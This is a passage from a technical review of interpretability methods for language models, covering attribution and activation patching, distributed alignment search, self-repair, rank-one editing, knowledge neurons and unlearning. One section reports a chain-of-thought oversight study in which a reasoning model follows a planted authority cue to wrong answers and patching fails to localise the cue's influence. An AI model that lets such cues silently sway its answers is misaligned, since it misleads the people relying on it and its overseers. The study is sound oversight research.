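Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, in which two large effects nearly cancel. If a site raises m by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the second part by 11% reduces the estimated total to 0.01. To reduce these failures, they recompute the attention weights exactly and repeat the estimate, switching off the gradient through one layer at a time.

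Researchers use the estimates to draw up a shortlist of sites, then patch those. Patching reveals which sites the estimate ranked too high, but it can't recover important ones left off the shortlist. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, on sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". A head that detects the repeated name ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

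They trace most of the error to nonlinear computation in the layers after the patched site, and correct it by adding a second-order term:

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is a′ − a, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. In the GPT-2 name task, the correction reduced the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects from 18% to 12% of the range of true effects. Applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error to 3%. The correction helped much less with factual recall, the task that Meng and colleagues studied. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell only from 53% to 49%, even with five steps.

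A few exact measurements can help where the formula does not. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the attribution error for a given component tends to have the same sign on every prompt of a task. They measured the errors on some prompts and used them to correct the average effects estimated for others. For factual completion in two Qwen models, this reduced the error in those averages by 75% to 79%.

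### Searching for a named variable

Ordinary patching shows that a site affects the output, but not what the site represents. Interchange interventions test whether the site represents a particular step in a hypothesised algorithm. The Stanford AI Lab's blog gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum at some site, and then adds the third. That sum would be 4 for the input 1, 3, 5 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 6. If the researcher runs the first input but copies in the site's activation from the second, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. The inputs normally give 9 and 15, so an output of 14 is much more specific evidence than a return to the clean answer. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

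A variable may lie along a direction that spans several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units contain p and q rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. With p = 0 and q = 1, the units are −0.34 and 0.94. With p = 1 and q = 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28. If the first unit stored p, copying its value from the second case into the first case would make the output true, but the sum is only 1.54, so the output stays false. If the researcher instead undoes the rotation in both cases, copies the first coordinate and rotates back, the output becomes true, as predicted.

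Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. It replaces part of an activation h from one input with the corresponding part from another:

h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of R are k orthogonal directions. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. DAS combines the causal and representation-based approaches. Like a probe, it searches for directions that represent a concept, but it selects them by how swapping the activations along them affects the output.

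A perfect score can be misleading about what the directions represent. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found directions for the relation between the two words with 100% interchange accuracy. Further analysis showed that these directions contained the identities of the two words separately. The interchanges could therefore have succeeded by copying both words, from which later layers computed the relation. In a different network, trained to compare two pairs of objects, the directions for "these two are equal" didn't separate into the identities of the two objects.

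The method also relies on being restricted to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrary nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. With such maps, a language model with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy at choosing between two names in their experiments. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that even with linear directions, a swap can succeed through a direction that is normally dormant.

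*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that represent the carried digit when a model adds four-digit numbers, using a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns how many directions to include. On new problems, swapping the values along those directions produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The carry might be encoded nonlinearly, but this is hard to test because a search that allowed any nonlinear map could succeed whether or not the model used a carry.

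### Content and language in translation

In November 2026, Qian and Scherrer used patching in *Language Defaults Before Content* to separate the content of a model's output from its language. They chose sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

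An improvement could come from the sentence's content or from a general signal such as "write English". The main control therefore copied the state from a different sentence in the same translation direction. In pairs where the good run's target was English, patching had little effect before layer 15. The group scored how closely each output matched the English reference translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. Patching improved this score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 points at layer 16. With the state from the wrong sentence, the improvements were almost the same, at 7.8 and 28.5 points, so the jump came from a switch to English rather than a transfer of meaning.

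Whether the patch came from the right sentence began to matter one layer after the switch to English. In pairs where both runs were translating into the same language, the right sentence's advantage over the wrong one grew from 0.4 points at layer 16 to 4.4 at layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, patching from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while patching from a different question left accuracy near chance. In Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, content also began to matter one layer after the switch to English.

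Qian and Scherrer add a third stage, around layer 24 in Gemma, where the model selects a specific non-English language. The evidence for this stage is weaker. For closely related languages, patching changed the output language in at most 12% of cases for Norwegian and Swedish and at most 8% for Ukrainian and Russian.

As they acknowledge, these layers show where information is available at the last token, which may not be where the model computes it. Earlier layers could have computed the content at other tokens, with an attention head in layer 17 only copying it to the last token. An early patch could also fail because later heads read the original target language from the prompt again.

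The study also found a mismatch between SAE features and causal effects. At the layer where the switch to English began, patching switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English, but adding or removing the SAE features associated with the languages left the rate at 0% to 5%. For the closely related languages, a small set of SAE features captured over 90% of the direction between them, yet changing those features had almost no effect. A search that started from interpretable features would have missed the signal that patching found at that layer and overestimated the effect of the features that distinguish the related languages.

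### An authority cue that patching did not localise

Another study from November 2026, Li, Ma and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, reports a failed search. The researchers gave 398 multiple-choice questions to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons in writing before it answers. One version of each question included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. The model chose that option in 112 cases. It had answered 48 of those questions correctly without this cue, so the cue plausibly caused those mistakes.

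The cue's influence was easy to detect without looking inside the model. Another language model, given the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, identified whether the cue had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning wasn't needed.

To locate the cue's influence inside the model, the group copied activations from the run without the cue into the run with it. They calculated normalised recovery as above, with m as the correct option's logit minus the suggested option's, and limited scores to between 0 and 1. They then compared recovery on questions where the cue had changed the answer with recovery on control questions where it hadn't. A site specific to the cue's influence should show more recovery on the first set.

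They ran seven tests:

- a comparison with control questions matched by subject;
- a check on whether the position of the suggested option explained the effect;
- a repeat of the comparison after the model had finished reasoning;
- a test that chose candidate layers on separate questions;
- a scan over six layers and the last 24 tokens, with 33 changed questions and 33 controls;
- a patch of the best sites from the scan together;
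- a test of whether sites chosen on some questions worked on others.

Recovery was higher on the changed questions only in the scan, which used the same questions for choosing sites and for scoring. The advantage disappeared in the last two tests.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The influence may be spread out and vary with context, or their methods may be too limited to find it. They also warn that the score makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose the cue lowers m from 4 to −2 on a changed question, and a patch raises it by 3, half of the drop, so recovery is 0.5. On a control question, the cue lowers m only from 4 to 3.5, and a patch raises it by 0.5, so recovery is 1. The control has the higher recovery although its patch raised m by much less. A negative difference between the groups therefore doesn't show that the site matters less on the changed questions.

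Copying activations from the run without the cue into the run with it, where the model defers to the professor, is a removal test. It would miss a cue that reaches the answer by two routes if either route is enough on its own. Copying activations from the run with the cue into the run without it could reveal both routes, but none of the seven tests did this. The scan also took place after the model had written its reasoning. By then, the cue's influence could have been in the reasoning text, where attention heads can pick it up from tokens earlier than the last 24.

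The result counts against a single dominant site among those tested. It can't show that the influence has no location at all, because a large enough patch always works. For two prompts of equal length, copying the residual stream at every token after any layer reproduces the other run's answer exactly. A failed search is therefore evidence about how small a sufficient set of sites can be, and it is stronger if the researcher can say how large an effect the search could have missed. Kramár and colleagues estimate this by patching random groups of the sites not checked individually. If these patches consistently do little, that puts a statistical limit on the effect of any site the search missed.

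## When interventions on activations mislead

Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the professor's influence was spread out or their patches were unable to reveal it. Similar doubts arise when a search succeeds, because an intervention changes one part of a network but the experimenter measures how everything after it responds. That response can hide a component's role, exaggerate it, or produce an effect that never occurs in the unaltered network.

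### Self-repair after an ablation

In the name task described earlier, GPT-2 small has to choose between two names, and three attention heads known as name movers help copy the right one to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the model still clearly preferred the right name. Its margin, the right name's logit minus the other name's, fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounted for part of the recovery.

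Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it using a head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to the correct word's logit without going through later components:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit. Ablating the head removes all of that effect but lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Someone who judged the head by ablation alone would underestimate its direct effect by more than half.

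Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models by replacing one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. They think most searches for important components still work, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. That is less reassuring for the name movers, because removing all three reduced the margin by only about a tenth.

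Some self-repair comes from normalisation rather than backup. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as only a rough guide.

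Another mechanism is that removing a component also removes any later response that was offsetting it. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also stops the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. This smaller drop can be mistaken for the neuron compensating for the lost head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of release explains self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in those neurons by a factor λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). For each of 81 later directions, they measured the contribution E to the correct answer and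 fitted a line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A dormant backup should stay flat until the signal becomes weak and then switch on. A component that always opposes the signal should change steadily, with a negative slope γ. Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate values of λ fairly well.

This is good evidence that, at least on this one task, much of the apparent compensation was opposition already present before the intervention. The evidence for a single explanation is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity, and on GPT-2's name task, only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both processes in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one by one, existing suppression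 fell almost to zero and the response from backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to later ones didn't reproduce the backup response.

Ablation can also make a component look too important. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches whose sudden silencing disrupts song at once, although birds recover after permanent damage to it. They attribute the immediate disruption to disturbed downstream circuits, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does. A network with fixed weights can't recover in this way, so an ordinary ablation resembles the sudden silencing. Later layers may respond erratically because they receive activations that no real input would produce. A head's measured effect can therefore combine self-repair, which makes it smaller, with disruption, which can make it larger.

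Not every behaviour has a strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the circuits four models used for the concept of animacy, then searched what was left of each model for more. The second search found almost nothing, though it could have missed a backup spread over a much larger part of the network.

### Causes that single interventions miss

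Mueller distinguishes backups from overdetermination, where two causes act at the same time and either would be enough, as in network C. A less extreme version can arise whenever a unit's response levels off. Suppose a unit's output is

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x starts at −3 and each of two active neurons adds 6. With neither neuron active, the output is 0.05. With one it is 0.95, and with both it is almost exactly 1. Removing either neuron lowers the output by about 5%, while removing both lowers it by about 95%. The small effects are measurable, but researchers often keep only components whose effect exceeds some cut-off, and a cut-off of 10% would exclude both neurons.

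A restoration test would identify both neurons, since activating either one on a prompt where both are off raises the output from 0.05 to 0.95. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, neither kind of result limits the other without further assumptions.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a large gap of this kind for one of GPT-2's name movers. Restoring the head's output in the corrupted run raised the margin by 2.575, but removing it from the clean run lowered the margin by only 0.294. They call the difference an interaction:

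interaction = removal effect − restoration effect = 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281

It measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. A negative value can mean that other components also perform the head's function, and a positive value can mean that the head needs other components to be active. For heads that detect a repeated name, restoration had almost no effect, because the corrupted prompts had no repeated name and later heads lacked the input they needed. Removal revealed these heads but ranked several backup heads far too low.

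The effects of single heads also don't predict the effects of groups. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with those from corrupted prompts, the margin fell by 3.68. When they did this only to the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task, it fell by about 4.8. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit's outputs had been replaced.

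How much single patches can miss depends on the connection between the sites. Suppose site A feeds site B, so that normally b = e(a). An experimenter who patches A lets B respond, so b still equals e(a). One who patches B leaves A at its original value a₀. Every state that either experiment reaches therefore satisfies

(a − a₀)(b − e(a)) = 0

The output could depend on this product without either experiment revealing it. If e is a straight-line function, the undetected term is a simple quadratic. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that if e is a normalisation, the simplest polynomial that can go undetected has degree 5, and if e is a softmax, no polynomial can go undetected. These results apply to idealised pairs of sites, but they imply that nonlinear connections between sites can make single patches more informative.

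Single interventions can also miss the early steps of a computation when a search keeps only sites with a visible effect on the answer, because the answer can depend on a later step without depending on the earlier step that produced it. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never fallen. In a small language model, an earlier search for the features that continue numbered lists had found one in layer 3 without finding anything that produced it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer, and found earlier features that detect individual numbers and increasing sequences.

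### How corruption and scoring change the map

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) re-examined the evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues had corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the subject. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, on 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was two to five times weaker, depending on how many layers they restored together.

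The score mattered as well. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token dominates in the top left cell, while the middle tokens have the larger total in the bottom right, even though both results come from the same model and the same facts.

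Part of the reason is that probability isn't proportional to logits. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the first from 50% to 88%, but raising it from −6 to −4 raises the probability only from 0.2% to 1.8%. A site can therefore seem much more important just because its patch moves the model across the middle of the range. Probability can also hide components that make the right answer less likely. In GPT-2's name task, one corruption left the right name with a probability of 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points. Zhang and Nanda's probability score missed a harmful head that their logit score detected.

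Noise may also disturb mechanisms unrelated to the missing information. On clean prompts, 58% of the name movers' attention went to the right name. After noise, their attention was split almost evenly between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring an earlier group of heads that guides this attention recovered the whole margin when the corruption was a replaced name, but only about half of it when the corruption was noise.

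Results also depend on whether layers are restored separately or together. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLPs at once. Zhang and Nanda found that for groups of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of restoring them together was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects. The MLPs may do something jointly that none does alone, so the result is evidence about the group and doesn't show that any one layer in it has a large effect.

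Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement prompts and logit differences where possible, but they don't claim that the results from noise are illusions. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. The choice of replacement also affects the results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removal and restoration ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically when the corruption swapped the two names (a correlation of 0.919), but not when it used three unrelated names (0.509). However, swapping the names hid heads that detect repetition.

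Ablations have a similar problem. Ahmad and colleagues found that setting an activation to zero or to its average removes different amounts of signal on different prompts. On some prompts, zero lies far outside the activation's normal range, so the ablation can reverse the signal instead of removing it.

### Paths that the network normally leaves inactive

When researchers patch a direction instead of a whole layer, they can change the behaviour through a path the network doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

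Suppose x is 1 when the prompt has some property and −1 when it doesn't, but no later part of the network reads x. The second unit, y, strongly affects the output but is 0 on every prompt. The network uses the property through a different route altogether. An experimenter now takes a prompt without the property, where (x, y) is (−1, 0), and copies in activations from a prompt with it, where (x, y) is (1, 0):

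| What the experimenter copies | New values of (x, y) | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| x alone | (1, 0) | None |
| y alone | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both units | (1, 0) | None |
| The direction halfway between x and y | (0, 1) | Output changes |

In the last row, the direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two prompts is (2, 0), and its component along v is (1, 1). Adding that to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The patch has turned a difference in x, which the network ignores, into a change in y, which normally never changes. The direction seems to represent the property and to control the output, but it tracks the property through x and affects the output through y.

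Distributed alignment search could find such a direction, because it searches for any direction that makes swaps succeed. In this example, the warning sign is that copying one direction within the layer has an effect but copying the whole layer does not. This may be less obvious in a real layer that also carries some of the genuine signal. In that case, the experimenter can split the direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that does not, and patch each separately.

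Wu and colleagues replied to this criticism in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that explanations found by distributed alignment search still let researchers predict and control the network's behaviour. This is a good defence if the aim is control, but it isn't enough to establish a location, because the direction in the example controls the output on prompts where the network never uses y. However, a unit that is inactive on every prompt in an experiment may be active on others, in which case the patch reveals a real mechanism in the wrong context.

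### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even with perfect scores and no inactive paths, the tests may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive or of two inputs, A and B. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit (a subset of its neurons and connections).

They found 85 circuits that reproduced the output perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Working in the other direction, they started from two algorithms:

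- (A or B) and not (A and B);
- (A and not B) or (B and not A).

The first algorithm computes whether either input is on and whether both are, while the second computes two one-sided differences. Both matched the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in a total of 159 different placements.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Selecting the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

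These networks are tiny, and exclusive or has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A richer task should rule out more wrong explanations, and the number of explanations did fall as the networks learned up to four logic gates at once. But a language model also has far more possible circuits, too many to list. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

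Several explanations may be acceptable if each is useful for prediction or control, but the differences between them matter for claims about storage, because someone who wants to edit the behaviour has to choose a place. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which hypotheses the available interventions can't tell apart. If some neurons appeared in all 85 circuits, researchers could be more confident that the network depends on them.

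Méloux and colleagues used simple rules for matching neurons to logical values. Sutter and colleagues' proof, mentioned earlier, covers maps without such limits. If a layer's activations are different for every input, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from them, compute the hypothesised variable itself, and then choose activations that lead to the predicted output. The interchange then succeeds because the map computes the variable, which is no evidence that the network does.

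### Which controls help

Paired ablations are the best available check for self-repair. Gong and colleagues measure a head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2's name task, this separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating heads singly in the intact model. The method needs a known set to remove first, so it can't find two redundant causes when both are unknown. To find those, researchers have to search over groups of components or activate components as well as remove them. Evidence beyond the name task is also modest: the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.123.

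The growth in a backup's effect could be a general reaction to damage. To check this, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the output. Removing these sets gave an AUROC of only 0.40, so the backups responded specifically to the loss of the name movers. A random site with little effect on anything would have been a much weaker control. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same principle to an image model, using disturbances of the same size but unrelated to what the removed block computed. There too, the compensation depended on the block's content, not just the disturbance's size.

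Testing on held-out inputs protects against choosing sites that scored well by luck, like the ones in Li and colleagues' scan whose advantage disappeared on other questions. A few prompts on which two proposed circuits should give different outputs may help more in choosing between them than many prompts of the kind already tested. New prompts may also show whether a supposedly inactive path is ever active, but a patch through such a path can keep succeeding on new prompts of the same kind.

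Restricting alignment maps to rotations or other simple functions limits how much of the computation the map can do itself. A restricted map can still produce the two-unit illusion, which requires only a single direction in activation space, and it may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. A researcher who allows a more flexible map can compare its success with that of the same search on networks with random weights, as is done with probes.

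## Testing a claimed location by editing it or planting one

Most of the interventions so far changed activations, not weights. If a model stores a fact in one layer's weights, changing those weights should change the fact, so researchers have often treated a successful edit as confirmation of a location. But this is weak evidence, because similar edits often succeed elsewhere too. Some researchers have therefore started to plant information in weights they choose, so that they know the correct location before they test a method for finding it.

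### Rank-one editing

After their causal tracing of facts, Meng and colleagues edited one of the middle MLPs. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes the second of the MLP's two weight matrices, W, which turns the neurons' activations k into the MLP's output v = Wk. They treat k as a key that identifies the subject and v as what the MLP has stored about it.

To move the Space Needle to Rome, the editor records the key k* at the last token of "Space Needle". The editor then searches for an output v* at that position that makes the model answer "Rome", and replaces W with

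W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ

where u is a vector chosen so that u · k* = 1. The new matrix therefore gives W′k* = v*. For any other key k, the output changes by (v* − Wk*)(u · k), so ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose a u that keeps u · k small for other subjects. The added matrix is one column times one row, which is what "rank-one" means.

This formula does not depend on where the model stored the old fact. The edit needs a layer that receives a recognisable key for the subject, and later layers that respond to the new output. If three middle layers each add 2 to the logit of "Seattle", editing a different layer to add 10 to the logit of "Rome" changes the answer, even if that layer added nothing to the logit of "Seattle".

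### Tracing scores and edit success

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts it already completed correctly, such as which country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in.

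For each fact and layer, they ran causal tracing on the MLP outputs in a window of five layers. The tracing score was the share of the right answer's lost probability that restoring these outputs recovered, at whichever token gave the best result. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, such as Sweden instead of Spain, at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

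where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

For many facts, tracing located the fact in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 rather than layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J. Edits at layer 6 still had an average rewrite score of 99%. They were slightly less successful for facts with higher tracing scores there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The tracing score alone explained 1.6% of the variance in rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%.

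The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain among the other layers. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest.

Such a ceiling can't explain the whole result, because Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other kinds of edit. Besides ROME, they used a related method that spreads the change over several layers, and ordinary fine-tuning restricted to one layer or to five. They also varied the goal, with some edits making the model give the answer it had given when noise was added to the subject, and others lowering or raising the probability of the correct answer. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, so tracing could have explained much more than it did, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

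A relation did appear in a variant called fact forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject. This closely matches causal tracing. With fine-tuning, the tracing score explained about 3% of the variance beyond the choice of layer, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. The effect was statistically significant but too small to help choose a layer.

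These results may mean that causal tracing shows where a signal about the fact passes, rather than where the fact is stored. Tracing restores activations, and the weights that produced the signal may be in earlier layers. Alternatively, tracing may find storage well enough, but the best place to edit a fact needn't be where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues lean towards this second view. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have accumulated, and state their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

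Both readings could be true. Experiments on GPT-J can't distinguish between them, because nobody knows independently where the model stores the location of a Spanish university. On either reading, a successful edit at layer 6 is little evidence that the fact was stored there.

### Optimised edits at random heads

The result of comparing a claimed location with random sites depends on how well the experimenter edits each site. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this with truthfulness in Alpaca 7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then calculated the average difference between each head's activations on true and false answers and added it to that head's output as the model wrote. The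 edits made answers more truthful and worked far better at these heads than at 16 random ones.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the chosen heads are special. The probes select heads whose activations clearly differ between true and false answers, and the edit consists of that same difference. At a random head, the difference may be mostly noise, so the edit would work poorly even if the head could control truthfulness.

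Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. At the chosen heads, the optimised edit worked about as well as training across all the heads, but it often worked just as well at random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the full training, though probes on those five heads were all inaccurate. If that rate held for the whole model, about 200 heads would each count as storing truthfulness by this test.

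Each single-head edit acts through the output weights of one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of every head in that layer, so it can use information from 31 other heads. The probed heads also had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model rates answers rather than writing them. Still, a successful edit at a proposed site is weak evidence until the experimenter has tried equally hard to make one succeed elsewhere.

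### Knowledge neurons

A more specific proposal came from Dai and colleagues in 2022. They argued that a model stores each fact in a handful of MLP neurons, usually two to five, which they called knowledge neurons. Their score for a neuron with activation w is

score = w ∫₀¹ (∂P(γw)/∂w) dγ

where P(γw) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is γ times its normal value. Since only this neuron changes, the integral works out as P(w) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. The score is therefore a single ablation in another form, and it can miss redundant neurons in the same way.

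Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for singular words like "this" and another for plural words like "these". They identified the plural neuron in every pairing of a plural determiner with a noun that they tested. By the method's own measures, grammatical number was as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers.

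When Niu and colleagues switched off the plural neuron, plural words became less likely. So did "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns but more common with plural ones. This suggests that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The changes in probability were also mostly too small to change which form the model chose. In the four tests of agreement they report, switching off the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. For facts, they cite another group's evaluation, in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

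Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use and not knowledge. Finding grammar with the same method is weak evidence for this by itself, since a model could keep both facts and grammar in its MLPs. The small effect on the model's choices is stronger evidence, although the effect might also be small because other neurons hold the same information. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work that found separate groups of neurons, each able to express the same fact.

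ROME does much better at changing answers, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits depended on particular words. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. These failures count against the claim that ROME rewrites a single record of the fact. The edited layer might still store one direction of the fact, if the model stores the two directions separately and ROME changes only one.

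The neurons a search finds also depend on how the question is phrased. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) searched for knowledge neurons using several phrasings of each fact. They scored consistency as the share of all the neurons found that appeared for more than one phrasing. In Llama 3 8B, three search methods all classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent, with an average score of 0.03. The facts classed as consistent averaged less than 0.2, so even they shared few neurons across phrasings.

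Chen and colleagues then erased facts by setting the weights of the neurons found for one phrasing to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, the erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on the original phrasing and 0.04 on other phrasings. Erasing the neurons for all the phrasings together raised the score on other phrasings to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled.

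They propose that neurons are tied to a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects the neurons used for each question. Noisy searches could produce some of the same inconsistency, as they did with hallucination neurons. But the original claim would still fail, because a researcher would have no fixed set of neurons to edit.

### Unlearning and information in a known place

Unlearning methods try to remove information from a trained model while preserving everything else. They give a stricter test than inserting a false answer, because an attacker can look for whatever information remains. Some results suggest that it matters where in the model the change is made. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified weight vectors associated with hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely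 changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the models' use of them. Directly damaging the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that results depended heavily on how they chose the components to edit. They distinguish the MLPs that look up a fact from later components that extract it for the answer. They argue for editing the lookup stage, because an attacker may find another way to extract knowledge that is still in the residual stream.

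To know where the information was stored, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, planted it themselves. They first fine-tuned all the weights of two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 90% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They then randomly chose 10% of each model's value vectors, the weights that determine what each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. They taught each model the remaining questions by changing only the chosen vectors, then tried to make it forget those questions.

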